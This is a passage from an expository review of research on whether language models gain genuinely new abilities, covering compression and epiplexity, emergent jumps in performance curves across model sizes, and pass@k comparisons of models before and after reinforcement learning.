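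Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, while its network has tens of millions of parameters. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the information in the network came from the computation, which produced usable substitutes for a search that nobody can carry out. This is plausible, but they did not measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero's games, and the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much information they hold.

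All these cases compare the model with the process that generated its data. The datasets were far longer than anything the networks learned from them. So describing a network can take a longer program than the one that produced its data, while the network still contains much less information than the data.

### New relative to an observer

Epiplexity depends on the observer's time limit and on what the observer already has, so novelty in this sense is relative to the observer. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates financial crises. A learner that sees only the simulated prices may have a lot of structure to discover, but giving it the program's code can eliminate most of that.

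Once the data, the time limit and the observer's starting information are fixed, the epiplexity has a definite value, even if researchers can only estimate it, so novelty isn't a matter of taste. But someone has to choose them, and the time limit affects the result. With a generous enough limit, even AlphaZero's strategies reduce to the rules of chess and a search. Finzi and colleagues allow that a short program simulating the laws of physics might account for natural data too, though nobody could run it. In a dispute about a trained model, it makes more sense to choose a limit within the computing time available to the model's developers, because an observer who could run such a simulation would have no use for the model.

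The reply doesn't refute the data processing inequality either. Takahashi and Hayashi define a kind of "epiplexity" as the mutual information between a learner and the hidden structure of its environment, and this quantity obeys the inequality. If both sides stopped using the word "information", as Chalmers would advise, they could agree that training can't reveal how the unrecorded coin landed, but can produce a fast method where there was previously only a slow one. That speed matters for an open problem, because people want a proof they can have this year, and arguing that it was implicit in the axioms doesn't supply one.

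### From compression to ability

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues showed in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, could compress images and recorded speech better than the standard PNG and FLAC formats. This comparison leaves out the size of the model. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so including them would reverse the result for any ordinary collection of pictures. Huang and colleagues compared many public models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) and found that average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as the models compressed text better.

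That is good evidence that compression tracks ability in general, but much weaker evidence about any one ability. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum. A model that learns to add saves about 11 bits on that token, out of more than two million bits for the million tokens together. Its compression would improve by about five parts in a million, too little to notice in the average.

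Qiu and colleagues found that, among models with the same loss, the code needed to describe the model was shorter for larger models, despite their having more parameters. When developers balanced parameters and data to get the lowest loss for their compute, the code came to about one bit per parameter. Such models typically train on around 20 tokens per parameter, and each token takes at least two bits to encode, even with a very good predictor. This code therefore has room for only a few per cent of the training text word for word, even if it contains nothing else.

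Short codes also limit how much of a model's success could be luck. At most about 2 to the power of k models have codes of k bits. If k is small compared with the amount of training data, it is very unlikely that any of them would fit the data well by accident and then fail on new text of the same kind. Qiu and colleagues used this reasoning to obtain the strongest guarantees so far for models with billions of parameters. The guarantees cover average prediction on text like the training text, so they do not extend to unfamiliar tasks.

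Finzi and colleagues suggest that training on data with more epiplexity should help a model with unfamiliar tasks, although they say it doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. Besides the chess experiment, they cite a method that selects training text on which the loss is falling fastest. This method improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's results on other tasks, and the data it selected turned out to have higher epiplexity. But *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) calls the general claim "largely untested" and reports that the Pile, the text collection used in that experiment, has a serious limitation as a way of comparing selection methods.

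Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built a case where better compression accompanies worse performance. One artificial dataset had a highly repetitive background, and only a tenth of its sequences contained a clue that mattered for the later test. The other had a simpler, less repetitive background, but 95 per cent of its sequences contained the clue. Small networks compressed the repetitive dataset better in all three runs, but in two of them the networks trained on the other dataset did better on the test, which used an altered background. Li's score measures loss, not epiplexity. Because Li designed the data to produce this outcome, the experiment shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they do with real text.

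### Does compression imply understanding, or only recombination?

Compression suggests understanding most strongly when the compressed form is too small to hold a list of the answers. A model that encodes all 12,769 clock sums in 500 bits must contain something equivalent to the rule, because a list would take 87,000 bits. The inference does not hold for all compression, since a ZIP program shrinks a novel by storing repeated strings of letters only once.

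High epiplexity doesn't show understanding either. Suppose someone fills the clock table with random numbers and trains a network on many copies of each entry. The shortest overall description would store the table in the program, so the epiplexity would be about 87,000 bits, far more than for real addition. Epiplexity includes whatever is worth storing, whether a general method or a list of arbitrary facts. Krakauer and colleagues treat compression as one sign of emergence, but they also ask for internal variables, which a short code doesn't supply. Requential coding produces a list of selected texts, and nobody could tell from that list how the model adds.

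The writer Ted Chiang drew the opposite conclusion from compression in 2023, when he called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of the web", meaning that it holds an approximate copy of its training text and fills in the gaps. He accepted that a program could compress sums best by working out the principles of arithmetic, but he took GPT-3's mistakes with large numbers as a sign that it had not done so. That was a reasonable test of GPT-3, but the result doesn't show what compression in general can do. Unlike a ZIP file, which gives back only its original contents, a predictive model also gives probabilities to texts that nobody has written. If it has found the rule for clock arithmetic, it will answer the 8,938 sums that were missing from its training.

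Those answers could still be called recombination, but in the same sense as any Python program. The rule combines adding two numbers with taking a remainder, and the program for the table, like every other Python program, combines instructions that the language already had.

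## What performance curves across model sizes show

Plotting test scores against model size is the easiest way to compare a large model with smaller ones, because it requires only the models' answers, not their training text or parameters.

### Scores that stay flat and then rise

GPT-3's three-digit addition is the standard example of a sudden rise. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The 13-billion version got 8 per cent, and the full 175-billion model got 80 per cent. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes the 13-billion version as the second largest, so the curve has no points between 8 and 80 per cent.

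Wei and colleagues collected similar curves from five families of models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some prompting techniques also helped only above a certain model size. For example, getting a model to write out its reasoning beat asking for the answer directly only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

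On one test, a flat curve turned out to be poor evidence that larger models would also fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a network that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and no such change.

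Model size alone did not determine where a curve would rise. On 14 of the more than 200 tests in BIG-Bench, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data.

### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the way researchers score answers can produce such curves. Their argument starts from the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, they assume that it follows a power law:

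$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad p(N) = e^{-L(N)} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^{k}$$

N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. As the loss falls smoothly, the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly. But an addition test usually gives a mark only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has k tokens and mistakes in them are independent, the probability of getting the mark is p^k.

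Suppose that each digit is one token and that the answer has five digits:

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

Suppose a model answers addition questions whose answers have five digits, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 0.3 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2. Each step removes one wrong digit per answer on average, but the share of fully correct answers rises by about 3 percentage points, then 14, then 42. Small tests make this improvement look even more sudden. A model that gets each digit right with probability 0.3 will answer about one question in 400 correctly, so on a test of 100 questions it will probably score zero and seem unable to add.

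The same reasoning makes GPT-3's curve look less dramatic. For a three-digit answer, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to getting each digit right about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the time. These figures are rough, because about half the sums have four-digit answers and mistakes in a sum are not independent, since one forgotten carry can spoil several digits. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false, but defend it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

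### Changing the score

If the scoring rule causes a jump, scoring the same answers with a different rule should remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They counted how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, instead of checking whether it was exactly right. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. The researchers then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance when answers had to be exactly right. However, they had only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the smooth curve has the same large gap as the original one.

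The researchers could not run most of the other models with reported jumps, so they examined published BIG-Bench results. Over 92 per cent of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, both of which give full marks or none. This would be weaker evidence that the scoring rules produced the jumps if most BIG-Bench tests used those rules anyway. The jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the researchers replaced multiple-choice marks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities for all the options are from the correct answer.

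Some jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure is around a million). Anyone who searches that many curves will probably find a few such jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the score rose sharply at a certain size for some cutoffs. In another experiment, networks learned to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but the score jumped when a network got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly.

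The image experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump where the underlying performance has none, but they can't show that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Exact answers and loss thresholds

Wei, the original paper's lead author, replied in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but equally useless, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary.

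Wei is right about what users want, but partial credit could still help forecasters. He accepts that a smooth measure would be very significant if it predicted the exact score, but says he had seen no substantial evidence of one that did. In their original paper, he and his colleagues had looked for such a measure in six BIG-Bench tasks. The models' loss on the correct answers improved even at sizes where their scores were still near chance, but the researchers could not use this to predict the size at which scores would rise. Wei adds that the critique does not apply to some tasks. When models had to convert text from the phonetic alphabet, for example, the loss curve itself bent sharply.

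In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues give stronger evidence that some thresholds remain when the scoring changes. They pretrained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly.

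On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were exam questions in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval), and school mathematics problems in both languages. On these, every model stayed near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. A loss of 2.2 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option. It stayed flat above the same threshold, although this measure has no cutoff that could produce a bend. The Brier score was harder to interpret because it improved even before the threshold. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of one quarter has a Brier score of

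$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)^2 + 3\left(\tfrac14\right)^2 = 0.75$$

where lower is better. Before the threshold, the models did no better than this. A model can approach 0.75 from above just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without getting any better at choosing the right one. A smooth Brier curve can therefore hide a threshold, which weakens the evidence from LaMDA.

Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but the threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other model families, because loss depends on the text and on how developers split it into tokens. Their curves also bend rather than jump. Someone with results only from models with a loss above 2.2 could not have predicted the rise, but someone with results from a few models just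 below 2.2 could have extrapolated the trend.

### One training run at each size

Most curves have only one model at each size, so they also depend on each model's random seed, which determines its starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers of 40 digits. To make the task easier, they marked the position of each digit and had the networks write their answers starting with the units digit.

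At many sizes, most networks did either well or badly on the longer sums, with few in between. A researcher who trained one network at each size might have seen a steady improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. Suppose the share of successful networks at four increasing sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. A single run at each size could easily give two failures followed by two successes, which would look like a threshold even though the share rises steadily.

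Zhao and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the two groups. They scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, and the two groups remained. Their results don't support a purely gradual picture either. No single-layer network managed the longer sums, however wide it was, although such networks were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on. A group of successful networks appeared abruptly at three layers. The ability therefore required a minimum size, but most networks acquired it only at sizes well above that minimum.

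Training a large language model 80 times would be too expensive, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights in the last layers with random numbers and retrained them using 80 different seeds. The training data mixed news with multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. When a tenth of the mixture was exam questions, copies of the model with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it didn't give its answers in multiple-choice form, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Nearly all copies of a model three times as large scored at least 25 per cent.

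This split is mostly about the form of the answer, not knowledge of the exam subjects. Zhao and colleagues think that learning the multiple-choice format also explains the well-known jumps in MMLU scores. That can't be the whole explanation for Du and colleagues' models, because their scores on RACE rose smoothly from the start, and this reading test uses multiple-choice questions and example answers much as MMLU does. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder because it doesn't give the model a passage containing the answers.

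### Predicting a jump

Wei's post claims that some abilities are unpredictable even from models trained with half the computation. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to do better. They observed that fine-tuning a model on a task moves the bend in the curve towards weaker models, and that more fine-tuning examples move it further. They described the position of the bend with the formula

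$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where E is the pretraining loss at which scores start to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. To predict when a model will succeed without fine-tuning, one reduces D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

The researchers fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance on four benchmarks when given only a prompt. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the loss at which the scores of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models actually rose. The researchers also tested how early the method would have worked by leaving out the strongest of the small checkpoints. For MMLU and school mathematics problems, it could predict the rise from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary computation, and for the other two benchmarks from models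 trained with about half.

These were predictions of jumps that had already happened. Snell and colleagues also used Llama 2 to predict one that hadn't. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in a difficult programming test. They predicted that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no way to check this. A fourfold lead is also much smaller than the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for abilities that had already begun to improve.

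Fine-tuning could bring out an ability the small model already had, or it could speed up the formation of a new one. Snell and colleagues leave this open. Their forecasts work in either case, so a successful forecast isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

More recent work has improved average forecasts, but jumps are still hard to foresee. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that the predictability of task performance depends on how the models were trained. When researchers control the training closely, accuracy often follows a simple power law in the amount of computation, as Krajewski and colleagues reported in 2025. For models that different developers trained in different ways, predictions of task scores are much less reliable than predictions of loss.

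*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. It uses a network instead of looking for one formula because performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on others. Across 66 tasks, the forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The method also worked on model families it had not been trained on. But the average error can be low even if the method badly misses one or two sudden rises, and those could be the cases that matter to someone worried about a dangerous ability.

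### Examples in the prompt

Many of the tests behind these curves put a few solved problems in the prompt. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from such examples while its parameters stay fixed. If a prompt contains "sea → mer" and "bread → pain", a model may continue "milk →" with "lait", even without an instruction to translate into French.

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, argue that in-context learning, a general ability to use a prompt, accounts for much of what others have called emergent. On their view, the curves for arithmetic, exam questions and other tasks all record this one ability, which confounds the tests, rather than the arrival of a separate ability for each task. They conclude that models' capabilities "should not be overestimated".

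The argument is a good reason not to count 137 upward curves as 137 separate discoveries, but it explains less well how a model adds. Two solved sums hardly teach a model to carry, so most of what it needs must already be in its parameters. In-context learning alone doesn't explain the thresholds either. All four benchmarks on which Du and colleagues found a threshold had examples in the prompt, but so did several on which scores rose smoothly, including RACE.

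Even if the explanation were complete, it would only move the question of novelty to in-context learning itself.

### Sharp curves from old parts

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, a research institute at his university, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That phrase describes the older sense of emergence, and the shape of a performance curve is not evidence for or against emergence in that sense.

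The multiplication in the table applies to skills as well as digits. Suppose that solving a problem takes five different skills, and that a smaller model uses each of them correctly 50 per cent of the time, while a larger one does so 90 per cent of the time. The score rises from 3 to 59 per cent, although the larger model has no skill that the smaller one lacked. One would therefore expect a sudden rise if a model were combining old skills that had become more reliable. Michaud and colleagues have proposed that a sudden rise can also occur because larger networks learn more of the many small skills that text can teach, and a task becomes possible once a network has learned the last skill the task requires.

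A smooth curve is equally ambiguous. The share of correct digits could rise steadily with network size because larger networks gradually replace memorised sums with a general method of carrying, or because they just memorise more sums.

Wei and colleagues note that GPT-3's developers used the same amount of training text for every model size, so the largest model's lead in addition can't be due to having trained on more worked sums. It must have got more out of the text, but it could have scored 80 per cent either by storing more of the sums or by learning how to add.

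## Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning

A large model and a small one are different networks, so a gap between their scores can have many causes. Reinforcement learning allows a closer comparison, between the same model before and after training. In most of the studies below, the reward comes from a program that checks maths answers or runs the model's code. Scores usually rise, sometimes severalfold. The trained model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

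### Many tries at each problem

To tell these apart, researchers sample many answers to each problem from both models and look for problems that only the trained model ever solves. Their usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, then (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent tries all fail, so

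$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Chance of success on one try | 8 tries | 64 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10% |

Nobody knows p, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of k answers would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

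When k equals n, this estimate is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 if none was. A problem with p = 0.01 would then count as solved in about half of all experiments with 64 tries and as unsolved in the rest.

If training only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, the two models' scores should meet as the number of tries, k, grows. If training lets it solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead. The trained model can also lead with one try but fall behind with many. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, and after training it solves one 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. Its average score rises from 10 to 45 per cent with one try but falls from 99.9 to 50 per cent with 64.

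### Where the base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions trained by reinforcement learning on school and competition mathematics. It repeatedly found that the trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did.

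They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

| Training steps | Right on one try | Right at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the score on one try and lowered the score at 256 tries very slightly. The next 300 steps raised the one-try score by about 3 points and lowered the 256-try score by over 4. This later loss is harder to dismiss than the early one, which is too small to support a conclusion because three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 tries.

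The lists of solved problems are more telling than the averages. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Among some 50 programming problems, the model solved 23 before training and 20 after, and just one of the 20 was new. (The "before" model in the programming test wasn't a base model, since its developers had already tuned it to follow instructions.)

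Lack of variety in the trained model's answers only partly explains why it falls behind the base model at large k. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more varied, until the trained model's output was about as varied as the base model's, and it still fell short at large k.

Pass@k can also detect a gain. In distillation, developers fine-tune a model on long worked solutions written by a stronger model. A distilled version of a Qwen maths model scored higher than its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested.

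Two smaller results support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards, when it always chose the most probable token. The earlier model could already solve all 29 when sampled 64 times on each, and 23.5 per cent of its individual samples were correct. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training on a single problem significantly improved a model's mathematics, though one problem can hardly teach much mathematics. Verma (2026) also draws this conclusion, in a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand." in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook based on runs with one or a few processors.

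Part of the rise in single-try scores comes from better formatting rather than better mathematics. According to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, short training mostly teaches a model to present its answers in the required format. Longer training also added a real but modest gain in reasoning.

### Lucky guesses

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was correct, and this matters more as a model gets more tries. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. If the base model catches up by guessing, training may have added reasoning that pass@k doesn't show.

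Yue and colleagues replied that guessing can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. For school mathematics, they read all the successful answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved on fewer than 5 per cent of tries. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. For the trained model the figures were 25 and 23, so guessing was no more common before training than after. For the AIME, they first removed 12 problems that the base model sometimes got right without any reasoning. On the hardest of the remaining 18, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six.

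These numbers are small, and whether a solution is "sound" is a matter of judgement. One solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct is for a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model uses the right formula but adds the four groups of owners to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so its answer of 73 is right. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the reader wants to know if the model can find the method or requires every line to be true. The guessing objection is therefore weak for code and school mathematics, but it remains open for the hardest competition problems, where judging a few solutions differently could change the comparison.

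### Agents, where the gap persists

An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a search, reads the result and decides what to do next. Several studies of agents report the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, already tuned to follow instructions, to answer questions with a search tool. They extended pass@k to pass@(k,T), where T is the number of rounds the agent may use in each try. Their main test had 100 questions such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", where the agent must find the director's name before it can look up the nationality. With one try, the model scored 36.3 per cent before the training and 33.5 per cent after it. With 64 tries of up to five rounds each, the trained model solved 81 questions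 and the original solved 77. The trained model solved five that the original had missed, and missed one that the original had solved. They conclude that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges" what the agent can do.

The five-to-one split is weak evidence. If each of those six questions had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur 22 per cent of the time. In the same experiment, the trained model gained three and lost three of 100 maths problems unrelated to the training, which gives an idea of how much results can vary by chance. A question that the original model answers correctly once in a hundred tries has about an even chance of looking impossible after 64 tries.

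The questions also depended less on successive searches than intended. The original model answered 67 of the 100 at least once when it was allowed only one round, although Zhai and colleagues hold that one search can't answer such a question however often the agent tries.

Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on expert searches for the same 200 training problems, and it solved only 73 of the test questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning could solve nine questions that the fine-tuned copy couldn't, while the reverse was true of only one. Chance would produce a split like that about 2 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned copy's searches had also become much less varied. In 64 tries at each question, it produced about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 after reinforcement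 learning.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that the trained model stayed ahead of the original as both were given more tries on four benchmarks: programming over several rounds, calling software functions, querying databases, and a game of crossing a frozen lake. To find out why, they put both models in the same situation partway through a task and compared their next actions. The trained model's action was better in only 46.8 per cent of the programming situations and 42.8 per cent of those in the game. When the researchers first inserted a mistake, however, its next action was better in about two thirds of cases. After such a mistake, the trained model finished 38.5 per cent of the programming tasks and the original finished 22.9 per cent.

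Better recovery from mistakes can produce a wide gap in success rates at large k, even if the agent makes mistakes just as often. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, an agent makes a mistake at 30 per cent of them, and one unrepaired mistake ruins the attempt. An agent that repairs one mistake in ten completes about 0.2 per cent of its attempts, while one that repairs two in three completes 12 per cent. With 64 tries, the first has an 11 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and the second is almost certain to.

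Zhu and colleagues also measured how probable whole runs were. The trained agent's individual actions were not especially improbable under the model it was trained from. But small differences at each step multiply over a long run, and by the end of a successful one, the full text the agent had written was about 10^99 times more probable under the trained agent than under the earlier model. This ratio is for one exact wording, and a task can usually be completed in countless ways, so it is a poor measure of how much more often the trained agent succeeds.

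*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, describes a search agent that was trained on two kinds of task and also improved on four others. The paper likewise concludes that the gains go beyond sharpening. Transfer to new tasks is useful evidence, but it isn't enough to show this by itself, because old skills that had become more reliable would transfer too.

### Is it the tools?

Tool use is the obvious explanation for the split. Without tools, a model can draw only on its parameters and prompt, while a search brings in text that the model might never have produced itself. Zhai and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, and point out that their trained agent did not improve at mathematics when it had no tools. But they had trained it on search, not mathematics, so this result shows only that the search training didn't carry over to mathematics.

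Reinforcement learning also produces gains without tools. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the score on school mathematics from about 2 to about 18 per cent on one try, and also substantially raised the score with 32 tries. When they first fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised the score on one try but lowered the score with 32. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, narrows a model's range.

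This result is limited because the published scores for some of the earliest checkpoints leave out runs that failed to improve. It also rests on only 32 tries, and Yue and colleagues' base models often needed a hundred or more to get ahead, so a lead at 32 might not have lasted. Earlier fine-tuning can't fully explain the narrowing either, because Yue and colleagues' maths models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and still narrowed. However, their pretraining may have included instructions and worked solutions, as Olmo 3's did, which would make it less distinct from fine-tuning.

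In agent tasks, too, tools alone aren't enough to give the trained agent a large lead. Zhu and colleagues gave each model eight tries and varied the number of rounds while keeping the tools the same. The trained agent was well ahead when it had many rounds, but when it had few, its lead shrank and it fell behind on some tasks.

Task length explains more of the pattern. A competition problem may need one good idea, and a model that finds it in 1 per cent of its tries will very likely find it within a few hundred. A task with 20 dependent steps can push the chance of success so low that no practical number of tries reveals the ability, and modest gains in reliability then look like a new ability. This account fits both sets of results, but none of these studies varied task length while holding everything else fixed. The number of tries also accounts for some of the disagreement, since Zhai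 and colleagues stopped at 64 and Yue and colleagues went up to 1,024.

### Reweighting what is already there

Li and Liu offer a formula that makes the dispute more precise. Developers often want a model to earn high rewards without straying far from the model they started with, so they have it maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[R(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, and R its reward. The starting model gives answers with probabilities p₀, and the trained one with probabilities q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible q is

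$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_0(y\mid x)\;e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Li and Liu call this a free-energy account because physicists use the same mathematics for a system that balances low energy against disorder.

The factor can be enormous. Take a correct answer with a probability of 0.0001 and a wrong one with a probability of 0.5. Let the correct answer's reward be higher by 1, and let β be 0.1:

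$$\frac{q(\text{correct})}{q(\text{wrong})}=\frac{0.0001}{0.5}\times e^{1/0.1}=0.0002\times 22{,}026\approx 4.4$$

The correct answer is now 4.4 times as likely as its rival. If all the other answers are also wrong and earn the same reward as the rival, the correct answer's probability has risen from one in 10,000 to 69 per cent. With β at 0.2, it would have reached only about 1.5 per cent. A small change in the settings can therefore look like the sudden arrival of an ability, even though training has only multiplied a probability the model already assigned.

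Real training is less powerful than the formula because an answer can earn a reward only if the model produces it. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem in each round, so an answer with a probability of 0.0001 would turn up about once in 1,250 rounds. They also left out the KL term in their own training runs, so the formula doesn't strictly describe those runs. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on one problem can therefore change the network's answers to problems on which it never earned a reward, and the formula doesn't predict how.

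### Four situations

Li and Liu separate elicitation from creation using a model's accessible support, which is the set of behaviours it can produce within its budget. Training counts as elicitation if it changes the probabilities of behaviours already in the set, and as creation if it enlarges the set. They distinguish four situations according to where the desired behaviour starts out.

In the first case, the model already does the right thing fairly often, and good examples of that behavior are available. A typical task of this kind is learning to follow a format. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have much the same effect here, which is to elicit an ability the model already has.

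In the second case, the behaviour is rare but appears in enough samples. Li and Liu call this kind of training tail reweighting, and warn that people easily mistake it for creation because scores can rise so much. The 29 school maths problems are an example of this case.

In the third case, success requires a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes. Suppose that a proof needs two ideas and the model has each one once in a hundred tries, so it finds the whole proof once in 10,000. If a checker rewards the first idea alone, training can make that idea nearly certain, and the model then finds the whole proof once in a hundred tries. Search programs that keep promising partial solutions and tools that supply missing information can have a similar effect. Li and Liu count this as creation and credit it to the whole arrangement rather than to the reward alone. The agents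 that learned to recover from mistakes are plausible examples.

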